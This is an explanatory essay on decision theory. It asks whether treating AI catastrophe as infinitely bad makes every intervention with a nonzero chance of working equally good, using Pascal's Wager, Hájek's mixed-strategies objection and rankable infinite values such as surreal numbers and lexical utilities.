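# Would infinite AI-risk stakes make every nonzero-chance intervention equally good?

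## Pascal's Wager and the claim that AI catastrophe is infinitely bad

Pascal's Wager is the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal's argument that it is rational to believe in God because any chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice. Some arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) similarly treat a catastrophe that ends humanity as infinitely bad, and infer that any real chance of it outweighs whatever finite good AI could do. The philosopher Alan Hájek objected in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (2003) that an infinite reward would give every act the same infinite expected value, so Pascal's reasoning would support every act equally. Would infinite stakes likewise make every intervention against AI risk with a nonzero chance of working equally good?

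The question matters to anyone who has to divide money or effort. A funder might have to choose between a team that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, a campaign for an international treaty, and a project that will almost certainly achieve nothing. An argument that ranks AI risk above all other causes but ranks these three proposals equally is not much help. The audience for such arguments has also grown. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, September 2026) described an online panic after millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher.

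### Expected value, with finite and infinite numbers

The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket that pays $100 with probability 1/4, and nothing otherwise, has an expected value of $25. On the standard theory, $25 is also the ticket's fair price, the most one should pay for it, assuming every dollar matters equally. The economist Charles Jones applies the same multiplication to AI in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025). US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 0.01 × $10 million = $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

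Expected value can also rank interventions. Suppose a catastrophe has a value of −1,000,000 units and a probability of 10%, and nothing else is at stake. Doing nothing then has an expected value of −100,000. Programme A lowers the probability to 9%, which raises the expected value to −90,000, and programme B lowers it to 9.9%, which raises the expected value to −99,000. So A is worth 10,000 units and B is worth 1,000, but if A costs twenty times as much, B gives more value for the money. The comparison depends on the marginal probability, which is how much an intervention changes the probability of catastrophe, rather than on that probability itself.

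The assumption of infinite stakes replaces the million with infinity: either an AI catastrophe has value minus infinity, or averting it has value plus infinity. That takes a larger number system. The usual choice is the extended real numbers, which are the ordinary numbers plus a single plus infinity (∞) and a single minus infinity (−∞). Their arithmetic is simple and a little strange:

- ∞ + x = ∞ for every finite number x.
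- p × ∞ = ∞ for every positive finite number p, however small.
- ∞ − ∞ has no value.

Hájek, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, calls this kind of infinity reflexive. It is reflexive under addition because adding a finite amount leaves it unchanged, and under multiplication because half of it, or a billionth of it, is still ∞. As a result, ∞ − ∞ has no unique value, since adding 1, 5 or −1,000 to ∞ gives ∞ in each case.

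The gap in the arithmetic matters because programme A's worth in the finite example was the difference between two expected values. If both are −∞, that difference is undefined. The problem is worse for an act with some chance of +∞ and some chance of −∞, because it has no expected value.

Expected value also jumps when the probability of an infinite outcome reaches exactly zero. It is infinite at one in a billion and just as infinite at one in a trillion, but finite at zero. This conflicts with continuity, a common axiom of decision theory. Suppose someone prefers salvation to $1 and $1 to nothing. Continuity implies that some gamble between salvation and nothing is exactly as good for that person as a sure $1. If salvation is worth ∞, no such gamble exists. One can take this as a reason to keep infinite values out of decision theory altogether, though Hájek has argued that rationality does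 not require continuity.

In *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord blames the number system, which has only one positive infinity and so makes all infinitely valuable things equal. The St Petersburg gamble, for example, offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on. Every prize is finite, but there are infinitely many possible prizes and each adds one unit to the expected value, so the expected value is ∞. Ord points out that a one-half chance of playing this gamble has the same expected value as playing it for certain, and so does a version with every prize doubled.

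### The Wager in Hájek's reconstruction

Hájek gives Pascal's argument three premises:

1. A rational person assigns some positive probability to God's existence.
2. The values of the possible outcomes are those in the table below, where f1, f2 and f3 are finite numbers.
3. A rational person performs the act with the greatest expected value, if there is one.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
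|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f2 |
| Wager against God | f1 | f3 |

To wager for God, on this reading, is to take up a way of life that fosters belief and to keep to it until death. Nobody can abstain, because failing to start counts as wagering against. Write p for the probability that God exists. The expected value of wagering for God is

∞ × p + f2 × (1 − p) = ∞

and the expected value of wagering against God is

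f1 × p + f3 × (1 − p),

which is finite. By the third premise, then, a rational person wagers for God.

The attraction of the argument is that p can be almost anything. Pascal does not have to show that God's existence is likely, or even that it is more likely than one in a billion, because multiplication by infinity swamps the difference. He also seems to have meant something close to the arithmetic of the extended reals. "Unity joined to infinity adds nothing to it," he wrote, and Hájek takes him to regard salvation as the best thing possible, which no further happiness could improve. (Many retellings add an infinite punishment for unbelievers. The calculation does not need one: f1 can be any finite number.)

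Most critics of the wager attack its premises. A convinced atheist may assign God's existence a probability of exactly zero. Someone with very poor evidence might have only a range of probabilities, and if that range includes zero, the argument can't proceed. There may also be several possible gods who reward different beliefs. Hájek instead grants Pascal every premise but denies that the conclusion follows. His reason is that a mixed strategy, which leaves the choice between acts to chance, such as a coin toss, also has infinite expected value.

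### Leben's version for AI

In 2008, shortly before the physics laboratory CERN switched on the Large Hadron Collider, the chemist Otto Rössler filed a lawsuit arguing that the machine might create a miniature black hole and destroy the Earth. Most physicists thought this extremely unlikely, but none of them called it impossible. The philosopher Derek Leben's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (2020) begins with this case, which is a good test for any Pascalian argument about technology. If the end of the world has value −∞, then even an extremely small chance of it is enough to condemn the collider.

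Leben avoids that result with an extra requirement: a risk has to cross a threshold of plausibility before it counts. His argument against creating AI, in slightly different words, runs as follows:

1. A risk of infinite loss, once it is plausible, outweighs any finite expected benefit.
2. The destruction of humanity by AI would be an infinite loss.
3. There is a plausible chance that AI will destroy humanity.

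The conclusion is that the potential risks of AI outweigh all its potential benefits. Set out in Hájek's manner, with finite values g1 and g2, the choice looks like this:

| | AI would destroy humanity | AI would not destroy humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Create AI | −∞ | g1 |
| Do not create AI | g2 | g2 |

If the first column has probability p, creating AI has an expected value of p × (−∞) + (1 − p) × g1 = −∞, while not creating it has the finite value g2. This is Pascal's calculation with the sign reversed. Leben finds each premise "extremely credible", but he then counters the argument with a second catastrophe, in which humanity dies out because it lacks AI.

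Leben doesn't give the second premise enough support. He argues that extinction would destroy everything we know and care about, which he calls a catastrophe of "perhaps infinite loss". But the loss of everything people care about could still be finite, however large, and he drops the "perhaps" when he states the premise.

The plausibility threshold is odder. Leben gives no figure for it, and the expected-value calculation has no place for one. When the stakes are finite, a tiny probability can be ignored because multiplying it by the stakes may give a tiny expected loss. That reason disappears when the stakes are infinite, since 10⁻³⁰ × (−∞) is still −∞. The threshold therefore has to be a separate rule about which probabilities to take seriously, and anyone who adopts it is no longer simply maximising expected value.

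Leben lists four objections to Pascal's original Wager: that people cannot force themselves to believe, that believing for profit is morally objectionable, that infinite utility may make no sense, and that there are many possible gods. The first two are about belief, so they lose their force when the choice is whether to build a machine. Leben does not list the objection from mixed strategies, though Hájek's article had appeared seventeen years earlier. He sets aside the whole debate about Pascal, saying that he is borrowing only the Wager's structure, but Hájek attacked that structure.

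The choice Leben describes is also much simpler than a funder's, because in his table, not creating AI reduces the probability of an AI catastrophe to zero. A safety team or a treaty campaign can usually hope only to lower that probability, so −∞ stays in the expected-value sum whatever the funder does.

### Who has called the stakes infinite

The most literal statement of infinite stakes is about genetically modified crops rather than AI. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, define ruin as a loss from which a system cannot recover, and measure harm as destruction added up over the time it lasts. On these definitions, ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite. Any nonzero probability of ruin is then infinitely bad too, and no gain can outweigh it, because gains are "necessarily finite". The reasoning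 does not depend on anything specific to crops.

The weak step is from "for ever" to "infinite". It works only if the good that ruin destroys would have lasted for ever, and life on Earth will not last for ever. Taleb and colleagues have a second argument that doesn't rely on infinity. Someone who repeatedly takes a small risk of ruin will almost surely be ruined eventually. For example, taking a one-in-ten-thousand risk ten thousand times gives a probability of ruin of about 63%. They also need a cut-off much like Leben's. They write that some risks have "practically" zero probability, since the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years.

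In a report for the Global Challenges Foundation, *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, Pamlin and Armstrong (2015) count AI among twelve risks with a potentially "infinite impact". An impact is infinite in their sense if all human life ends, or if civilisation collapses into great suffering and does not recover. They add that this is not "a mathematical definition" and that nothing in reality can be infinite. They use the phrase to mark off risks for which the usual tools, such as putting a price on damage, start to fail.

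The report assumes another 50 million years of humanity, lives of 100 years and a population of 6 billion, which makes 3 quadrillion future people. At $28 million a life, it puts the loss at $86 sextillion, though the multiplication gives $84 sextillion. This figure is finite, and a planner could use it directly in the calculation for programmes A and B. It would be a mistake to cite the report as evidence that experts regard AI catastrophe as infinitely bad in the sense that Pascal's argument needs.

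Pamlin and Armstrong also quote the economist William Nordhaus, who gets an infinite total in a different way. He remarks that if the troubles of every future generation count in full, with no discount for time, the worries add up to 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞. This requires an endless series of generations as well as a zero discount rate. Any constant yearly chance of extinction, however small, makes the expected number of future years finite.

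Writers on AI risk in 2025 and 2026 have mostly not called extinction infinitely bad, even when they regard it as unlike any other loss. In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the Australian minister Andrew Leigh describes extinction as the loss of "the entire future stream of welfare". He still discounts that stream, though he objects that a 5% rate makes one life today worth more than 8 billion lives in five hundred years. In the published version of his study, Jones finds that even without counting future generations, the interests of people now alive justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk in most of the scenarios he considers. Imagining the Digital Future's essay *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (January 2026) goes furthest, calling all other efforts at resilience "meaningless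 if humanity goes extinct", but it ranks preventing extinction first without giving extinction an infinite value.

Most arguments for reducing AI risk rest on very large but finite stakes, often combined with probabilities that are not small, as the forum post *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* points out. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström illustrates how such arguments work and when they begin to resemble Pascal's Wager. If releasing a new AI model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths. If the calculation instead uses the 10¹⁶ people who might one day exist, an estimate he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the expected toll is 10 billion. Häggström is wary of relying on tiny probabilities multiplied by enormous stakes, and prefers to argue from the danger to people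 now alive.

He also says that some risks are too small to bother with. He supposes that crossing a street has a greater than 10⁻³⁰ chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, and people cross streets anyway. If the chance were exactly 10⁻³⁰ and 8 billion lives were at stake, the expected toll would be 8 × 10⁻²¹ deaths, which anyone can ignore. But if the catastrophe has a value of −∞, the expected value of crossing the street is also −∞.

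## The mixed-strategies objection and its replies, 1983 to 2012

Richard Jeffrey noticed the problem in 1983, in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*. In a passage that Hájek quotes, Jeffrey says that anyone would and should strongly prefer an act that gives a 99% chance of heaven to one that gives a 1% chance. But if heaven has infinite value, then 0.99 × ∞ = 0.01 × ∞ = ∞, so standard decision theory ranks the two acts equally, at the top. Three years later, Antony Duff went further. He wrote that no course of action can make it absolutely certain that a person will not come to believe in God. Every course of action therefore has some chance of ending in belief, and so has infinite expected value.

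Jeffrey's point applies to any two acts with different chances of the same infinite prize, which is roughly the choice a funder of AI safety faces. Duff's point also covers everything else the funder might do that day.

### From the coin toss to every act

Hájek's article develops both points. He imagines someone who tosses a fair coin, wagers for God if it lands heads, and wagers against God if it lands tails. If F is the finite expected value of wagering against God, the expected value of the plan is

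½ × ∞ + ½ × F = ∞,

the same as for wagering outright. A die works just as well: wagering for God only if it lands on six gives one sixth of infinity, which is infinity. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, use a lottery with a million tickets, and the answer is still ∞. The strangest of Hájek's gambles is to wager for God only on seeing a meteor quantum-tunnel through a mountain.

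The objection applies even without deliberate gambles like these. Someone who ignores the question and goes for a beer has a small but positive chance of ending up wagering for God, so going for the beer has infinite expected value. The same is true of a devil worshipper who does everything possible to avoid believing in God, because the effort might fail. In effect, everything a person does is a mixed strategy with some probability of wagering for God.

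Pascal's defender could answer that for some acts the weight is exactly zero. Hájek replies by appealing to regularity, the condition that a rational person gives probability zero only to contradictions. Finding God over a beer is unlikely but not contradictory, so under regularity it must get a positive probability. One argument for regularity is that, under the usual rules for learning from evidence, a person who gives something probability zero can never raise it. The philosopher Abner Shimony provided another in 1970, when he showed that people who violate regularity can accept a series of bets that might lose them money and cannot win them any. Pascal also has a reason to accept regularity, since it would support his premise that everyone should give God's existence a positive probability.

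Not everyone accepts regularity. Hájek and Jackson give the example of a radium atom that might decay at exactly noon. The atom could decay at any instant in a continuous stretch of time, so the standard theory gives each instant probability zero, even though the atom can decay then. But the mixed-strategies objection depends little on regularity. Hájek calls his own appeal to regularity "overkill". It is enough that people do in fact give some positive probability to ending up as believers, and the coin toss already shows that Pascal's conclusion does not follow from his premises.

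(Graham Oppy, in *Infinity in Pascal's Wager* (2018), locates the fault in a premise instead: Pascal's table lists two courses of action when there are many more. Hájek answers that decision theorists normally list only the pure acts and take the mixtures as given, but he allows that the label may not matter much. The argument fails either way.)

If every act has the same expected value, every decision is as good as every other, and practical reasoning is useless. Hájek takes this to be absurd and concludes that infinite values of this kind have no place in decision theory. Grumball (2013), in *Pascal's Wager*, traces the problem to an axiom that Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa set out for comparing lotteries: if two lotteries have the same best and worst prizes, one should prefer the lottery with the higher chance of the best prize. This seemingly obvious axiom fails when the best prize is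 worth ∞.

Doubting that the stakes are infinite doesn't break the tie. If someone thinks Pascal's premises are probably false but gives them a small positive probability, that probability times infinity is still infinity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* calls this "Pascal's Revenge". A funder who sees one chance in a thousand that human extinction is infinitely bad therefore faces the same tie as a funder who is sure of it. Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, finds a similar paralysis without any infinite prize. If the universe might contain infinitely many happy and unhappy people, the expected totals of good and bad are the same whatever anyone does.

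### Four options for AI

Hájek was writing about God, so the following application to AI is not his, and its figures are invented. Suppose that the probability of an AI catastrophe is 10% if a funder does nothing. A research programme would lower it to 8%, and a campaign of letters that almost nobody will read would lower it to 9.99999%. A reckless race to build the most powerful system first would raise it to 20%.

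With finite stakes, and nothing else to consider, expected value puts the research programme first, then the letters, then doing nothing, and the race last. With infinite stakes the results are these:

| Option | Probability of catastrophe | If catastrophe is −∞ | If survival is +∞ | If both are infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research programme | 8% | −∞ | +∞ | undefined |
| Letter campaign | 9.99999% | −∞ | +∞ | undefined |
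| Do nothing | 10% | −∞ | +∞ | undefined |
| Reckless race | 20% | −∞ | +∞ | undefined |

Suppose first that catastrophe is worth −∞ and survival has some finite value v. The research programme has an expected value of 0.08 × (−∞) + 0.92 × v = −∞, and the race has an expected value of 0.2 × (−∞) + 0.8 × v = −∞. The options' costs make no difference either, because subtracting a finite amount from −∞ leaves −∞. Only an act that brings the probability of catastrophe to exactly zero has a finite expected value, and it would beat all four options. Anyone who accepts regularity will deny that such an act exists.

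This tie is for last place, whereas the tie in Pascal's Wager was for first. In the Wager, a coin toss between a good act and a bad one is as good as the good act. When the infinity is negative, a coin toss between a perfectly safe act and a dangerous one is as bad as the dangerous one. The coin toss therefore doesn't undermine Leben's argument against creating AI, because not creating AI has a finite value in his table and still ranks highest. Hájek's objection undermines the argument only when it is extended from coin tosses to all acts. Someone who decides not to create AI still leaves some chance that somebody else will and that the result will destroy humanity, so the expected value of not creating AI is also −∞.

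The research programme gives a 92% chance of survival, the letters 90.00001%, doing nothing 90% and the race 80%. If survival is worth +∞ and catastrophe has a finite value, all four options have an expected value of +∞. A funder could therefore choose the race over doing nothing, doubling the risk of catastrophe, without lowering expected value. Only an act that made catastrophe certain would have a lower expected value.

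If both outcomes are infinite, the sum for the research programme is 0.08 × (−∞) + 0.92 × ∞, or −∞ + ∞, which is undefined. The other three sums are undefined for the same reason. This is worse than a tie, since there are no expected values to compare.

### Counting only the difference an act makes

A funder might protest that the 10% was there already. Surely what counts is the marginal probability. Bostrom lists a related repair for infinite worlds, which he calls the "causal approach". Measured against doing nothing, and with ∞ as the value of averting a catastrophe, the options come out as follows:

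- Research programme: 0.02 × ∞ = ∞
- Letter campaign: 0.0000001 × ∞ = ∞
- Do nothing: 0 × ∞ = 0
- Reckless race: −0.1 × ∞ = −∞

The last two lines are an improvement because they rank doing nothing above the race and below both helpful options. (The zero depends on the usual convention that 0 × ∞ = 0.) But the research programme still ties with the letters, even though it reduces the risk 200,000 times as much. Subtracting their costs doesn't break the tie, because ∞ minus any finite cost is ∞.

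The order of the calculation also matters, because research on AI safety might occasionally cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone build a dangerous system sooner. If the programme prevents a catastrophe with probability 3% and causes one with probability 1%, subtracting the probabilities first gives 2%, and 0.02 × ∞ = ∞. Multiplying each by infinity first gives 0.03 × ∞ − 0.01 × ∞ = ∞ − ∞, which is undefined, so a funder who wants an answer has to subtract first.

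### Does the danger of not building AI cancel the danger of building it?

Leben's counterargument to his own case depends on this arithmetic. In what he calls Catastrophe α, AI destroys humanity. In Catastrophe β, humanity goes extinct because it never built the AI it needed to survive some other threat. Leben argues that if both are plausible, their infinite disvalues cancel out, leaving only finite considerations. These favour AI, which might end poverty, disease, boredom and warfare, so he concludes that creating AI is always the better choice.

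Creating AI has an expected value of −∞, as before. What changes is the other option. If q is the probability of β without AI, and g2 the finite value of surviving without it, the expected value of not creating AI is now

q × (−∞) + (1 − q) × g2 = −∞.

On Leben's assumptions, creating AI and not creating it tie however large the benefits are, because the infinities can't be cancelled. Cancelling them would mean subtracting −∞ from both sides, and −∞ − (−∞) is undefined. Suppose that α has a probability of 10% and that surviving with AI is worth a million units. The benefits then contribute 900,000 units, but −∞ + 900,000 is still −∞.

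Leben could add a rule that finite benefits decide whenever the infinite parts tie. But they tie only because the extended reals treat every positive probability of −∞ alike. If α has a probability of 10% and β a probability of 1%, then α is ten times as worrying on any finite scale. A lexical ordering, which compares the chances of extinction first and considers benefits only when those are equal, would therefore favor not creating AI. Perhaps Leben means a cruder rule, in which any two catastrophes that cross the plausibility threshold offset each other. That rule is consistent, but nobody who fears extinction should accept it, because it would also let a 1% chance of β offset a 99% chance of α.

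He suggests that similar reasoning could apply to nuclear weapons, if there is a plausible chance of a holocaust both with and without them. That reasoning has the same gap, because two infinite dangers tie and the ordinary gains and losses of having the weapons can't break the tie.

### Maximising the chance of the prize

In 1994, the philosopher George Schlesinger proposed breaking such ties by probability. When expected values are infinite, he wrote, one should "try and increase the probability of obtaining the prospective prize". Wagering for God outright gives a better chance of salvation than letting a coin toss decide whether to wager, so one should wager outright. The philosopher Amanda Askell argues similarly in *Common objections to Pascal's wager* (2012) that rolling a die or drinking a beer is less likely to lead to heaven than some other act, and that this is reason enough to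 prefer the other act.

Hájek finds the principle plausible at first sight. His answer is that Pascal never used it. An argument that needs an extra premise is a different argument, and the original remains invalid. (Hájek's own repair is to replace ∞ with infinite values that shrink when one multiplies them by a half, so that no tie arises.)

This answer is fair to Pascal's text, but it gives a funder no reason to avoid the principle. Schlesinger's rule puts the four AI options in the order almost anyone would choose: research programme, letters, doing nothing, race. Comparing the options in pairs can give the same order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes rules under which one option is better than another if the expected difference between their payoffs is positive. Subtracting the probabilities before multiplying by infinity puts the research programme ahead of the letters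 by 0.0199999 × ∞. Only the sign of the infinity affects this result, since the option with the lower probability of catastrophe always wins.

The rule doesn't account for cost, though. If probability settles every comparison, a letter campaign that costs a trillion dollars is better than doing nothing, and any further reduction in risk, however slight, is worth any finite sacrifice. The rule is sensible for a fixed budget, which should be spent to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible. But it also implies that the budget should keep growing as long as another dollar lowers the risk at all.

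Hájek and Jackson raise a different worry, about what the options are. When the outcome is partly outside a person's control, the choice is no longer simply between wagering and not wagering. The act that maximises the chance of the desired outcome might be trying to wager, intending to wager, or something else, and Pascal's two-row table includes none of these. A funder has the same problem, because nobody can choose an 8% risk directly. The funder can only choose a grant, with a rather uncertain estimate of what it will do.

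### Repeating a failed gamble

Monton (2011), in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*, defends Pascal without adding a premise. Suppose that an atheist rolls an n-sided die and will believe in God if it lands on 1. Before the roll, this plan has infinite expected value. If the die lands on another number, the atheist faces the same choice as before, and whatever made it rational to roll the first time makes it rational to roll again. For any finite n, repeated rolling will eventually produce a 1 with probability 1. Monton argues that since the atheist can foresee this, the sensible thing is to skip the rolling and believe.

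Hájek had anticipated something like this in a note. He wrote that if the coin lands the wrong way, the person's expectation doesn't change, since on Pascal's view it is infinite "whatever you do next". Monton thinks this is a mistake and compares the gamble to a ticket with a 10% chance of winning $500. The ticket is worth $50 before the draw and nothing once it has lost.

Monton is right about the ticket, because a plan that has failed is worth no more than what it now offers. But Hájek's claim was about whatever the atheist does next, and he thinks any such act has some chance of leading to belief. Monton can show that the atheist must roll again only if there is something the atheist could do after a failed roll that has no chance of leading to belief.

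S. Robertson's reply in 2012 grants Monton the repetition and changes the dice. The atheist rolls a die with 4 sides, then one with 9, then 16, then 25, and so on, always looking for a 1. Each roll has infinite expected value when its turn comes. The probability of failing every time is

3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × 24/25 × …

The chance of still not believing is 3/4 after one roll, 2/3 after two, 5/8 after three and 3/5 after four. After n rolls it is (n + 2)/(2n + 2), which approaches 1/2 from above. So a person can follow Monton's advice forever and still have a 1/2 chance of never believing.

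Kenny Easwaran and Monton replied in the same year that an atheist who rolls faster and faster could finish the whole infinite sequence within a minute, and would then have to decide again what to do next. They proved that if someone gambles at uncountably many moments, with a positive chance of believing at each, that person will believe at one of those moments with probability 1. They concede, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that nobody could physically roll so many dice, but they think a real person should do what an idealised version of that person would end up doing.

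In the exchange over Pascal, everyone assumes that a person who fails to wager for God can try again, and that one who succeeds won't go back, so repetition makes success more likely. With AI, repetition can make catastrophe more likely, because catastrophe is permanent and a civilisation has to survive every period. Robertson's dice can represent this if the 1 stands for catastrophe. A civilisation that faces the same positive risk every century will eventually be destroyed, with probability 1. If the risk instead falls from 1/4 to 1/9 to 1/16 and so on, the civilisation has an even chance of lasting for ever.

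Monton also admits that his argument does not cover delay. An atheist could decide to start believing in 50 years. They might well die first, but as long as they have some chance of living that long, the plan has infinite expected value, and no failed roll during those 50 years would give them a reason to change it. If human survival is worth +∞, a funder could make the same argument for postponing all safety research until 2076.

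Monton's other concession matters more. His argument works only for people who can decide to believe in God, and many can't. They can only try, and they may come to believe even if they don't try. Monton grants that for them, carrying on with an ordinary atheist life arguably has infinite expected value too, so his argument gives them no incentive to try.

Nobody can bring about humanity's survival at will. In the example, if a funder rolls a die to decide whether to pay for the research programme and loses, humanity still has a 90% chance of surviving without it. The objection to Pascal had to rely on a much smaller chance, that someone who was only having a beer might come to believe in God.

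## Infinite values that can be ranked, 2003 to 2025

The ties among the four AI options all come from one rule of arithmetic, that p × ∞ = ∞ for every positive p. The rule fails in number systems where half of an infinite number is smaller than the whole. Hájek, after arguing that Pascal's Wager is invalid, used such a system to build a valid version of it. He set two requirements for any repair:

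- Overriding utility: the value of the prize must outweigh every other value in the calculation, however small the probability of winning it.
- Distinguishable expectations: a plan with a smaller chance of the prize must have a smaller expected value.

An infinite prize outweighs any finite value, however small the chance of winning it, but every plan with a nonzero chance then has the same expected value. With a prize of a million units, plans more likely to succeed have a higher expected value, but a small enough probability makes that value trivial, so the prize no longer outweighs everything else.

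### Four ways to repair the Wager

Hájek's first repair uses the surreal numbers, which the mathematician John Conway introduced in the 1970s. Conway builds each number from two sets of earlier numbers, and the new number is greater than everything in the left set and less than everything in the right set. Two empty sets make 0. A left set containing 0 and an empty right set make 1. After infinitely many steps, a left set containing 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, with an empty right set, makes ω, the first infinite number. A left set containing 0 and a right set containing 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on make 1/ω, an infinitesimal, greater than zero but smaller than every positive ordinary number. Further steps give ω − 1, ω/2, √ω and ω². The usual rules of algebra apply to all these numbers, so ω − ω = 0 and ω/2 < ω < ω + 1.

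If salvation is worth ω and p is the probability that God exists, wagering for God has an expected value of pω plus something finite. Tossing a coin to decide whether to wager has a lower expected value, ½pω plus something finite. Going for a beer still has infinite expected value, since it might end in belief, but a much smaller one. Hájek thinks a defender of Pascal could accept this, as long as the options are ranked correctly.

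The lexical repair gives every outcome two ordinary numbers, one for earthly value and one for heavenly value. Salvation has one unit of heavenly value, so a chance p of salvation is worth p units. Heavenly value comes first, and earthly value only breaks ties. Wagering outright is worth p units of heavenly value and the coin toss is worth p/2, so wagering outright is better no matter how much earthly pleasure the coin toss brings.

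A third repair treats salvation as a finite pleasure that lasts for ever. It compares long-run average pleasure, which is 1 for salvation and 0 for a life whose pleasures stop at death. The fourth gives salvation a finite value large enough to persuade even the most sceptical person who gives God a positive, non-infinitesimal probability.

### The AI options revalued

The same methods work for AI risk. Suppose catastrophe is worth −ω and survival is worth a finite value v. In the lexical version, catastrophe scores −1 on an overriding scale, whose score is listed first in each pair below.

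| Option | Probability of catastrophe | Surreal expected value | Lexical expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research programme | 8% | −0.08ω + 0.92v | (−0.08, 0.92v) |
| Letter campaign | 9.99999% | −0.0999999ω + 0.9000001v | (−0.0999999, 0.9000001v) |
| Do nothing | 10% | −0.1ω + 0.9v | (−0.1, 0.9v) |
| Reckless race | 20% | −0.2ω + 0.8v | (−0.2, 0.8v) |

Both methods rank the options by the risk they leave, as Schlesinger's rule did. The surreal values also measure how far apart the options are. Compared with doing nothing, the research programme gains 0.02 × (ω + v) and the letters gain 0.0000001 × (ω + v), so the research is worth exactly 200,000 times as much. A funder with a fixed budget can use that ratio to compare risk reduction per dollar, as with programmes A and B in the finite example.

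The sums that were undefined now have values too. If survival is also worth ω, the options are worth 0.84ω, 0.8000002ω, 0.8ω and 0.6ω. A programme that prevents catastrophe with probability 3% and causes it with probability 1% is worth 0.03ω − 0.01ω = 0.02ω, whichever step comes first. Leben's two catastrophes cancel only if they are equally likely and equally bad.

Cost still hardly affects whether an option is worth having. Subtracting a trillion units from the research programme's value leaves it ahead of the letters, because the gap between them, 0.0199999ω, exceeds any finite number. If two programmes both leave an 8% risk, the cheaper one ranks higher, but a programme that leaves 8% ranks above one that leaves 8.0000001% at any finite price.

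### A dilemma for Pascal

Hájek does not think his repairs save Pascal's argument. Plain ∞ fits Pascal's belief that nothing could be better than salvation, but it makes tossing a coin to decide whether to wager as good as wagering outright. If salvation is worth ω instead, the coin toss is worse, but an outcome worth ω + 1 would be better than salvation, and one worth ω² would be better by an infinite factor. Adding a third scale of value to the lexical version also allows something better than salvation. So either the argument is invalid or salvation falls far short of the best possible thing.

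One might reply that human beings have a saturation point, a level of happiness beyond which further rewards make no difference. Hájek answers that God could have created people with a higher saturation point, and that leaves the question of why he didn't.

The AI argument doesn't face this dilemma, because it needs extinction only to outweigh finite benefits, not to be the worst possible outcome. If extinction is worth −ω, something else can be worth −2ω without contradiction. In *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, Jackson and Rogers (2019) argue similarly that the saturation-point objection is a bigger problem for Pascal's theology than for a reformulated version of the Wager about what to do.

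Any infinite number would rank the four options in the same order, but the choice of ω matters when another danger might also be infinitely bad. If some other catastrophe is worth −ω², then any positive ordinary probability of it outweighs a certainty of −ω. Anyone who says that AI risk comes before everything else therefore has to show that no other danger is worse. With plain −∞, nothing could be worse by definition.

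### Infinite ratios and the ozone layer

A different way out is to let only the ratios between values be infinite. Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, measures the value of an outcome A relative to another outcome B, starting from a base-point Z that is no better than either. With ordinary values u, this relative utility is

(u(A) − u(Z)) / (u(B) − u(Z)).

If Z is worth 0, B is worth 10 and A is worth 30, the ratio of A's value to B's, measured from Z, is 3. The ratio is infinite when a person would give up B for a gamble between A and Z with any nonzero chance of A. This definition uses only preferences between gambles, so it doesn't require anyone to say what an infinite amount of value is.

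Bartha drops the continuity axiom and keeps the other standard ones, including the rule that a higher chance of the better prize is preferable. He measures everything relative to salvation, which scores 1, while all earthly outcomes score 0. If God exists with probability q, wagering outright scores q. A mixed strategy that leads to wagering with probability p scores pq, which is lower.

For AI, the natural base-point is catastrophe and the natural comparison is survival. Each option's score is then its probability of survival: 0.92 for the research programme, 0.9000001 for the letters, 0.9 for doing nothing and 0.8 for the race. Costs don't affect the scores, because survival with a little less money also scores 1. The philosopher Howard Sobel had complained that a scale of this kind removes all the differences between ordinary goods. Bartha's answer is that choosing another comparison,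 such as a happy secular life, restores them.

Bartha also says that the usual argument is backwards, because calling salvation infinitely valuable relative to earthly goods already means that one would give up any earthly good for any chance of it. Likewise, the assumption that the stakes of AI are infinite describes a willingness to give up any finite good for any reduction in risk, but gives no reason to be willing.

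The closest precedent for the AI problem comes from environmental policy, where human survival is also at stake. Some ecological economists have proposed giving infinite value to the parts of nature that people need to survive. DesRoches (2020), in *On the Concept and Conservation of Critical Natural Capital*, shows a problem with this. Suppose destroying the ozone layer is worth −∞, doing nothing leaves a 95% chance of destruction, and intervening cuts the chance to 1%. Both options have an expected value of −∞, so they tie, as the funder's options did.

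A second problem is that infinite value hides differences of degree. In *The Relatively Infinite Value of the Environment*, Bartha and DesRoches note that saving a large region of habitat is better than saving a small one, yet the two would be equally good if both regions were infinitely valuable. DesRoches gives a climate example in which the safe limit is 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide. If crossing that limit is worth −∞, reaching 351 is as bad as reaching 551. He credits these objections to Mark Colyvan, James Justus and Helen Regan, who concluded in 2010 that the environment is not infinitely valuable.

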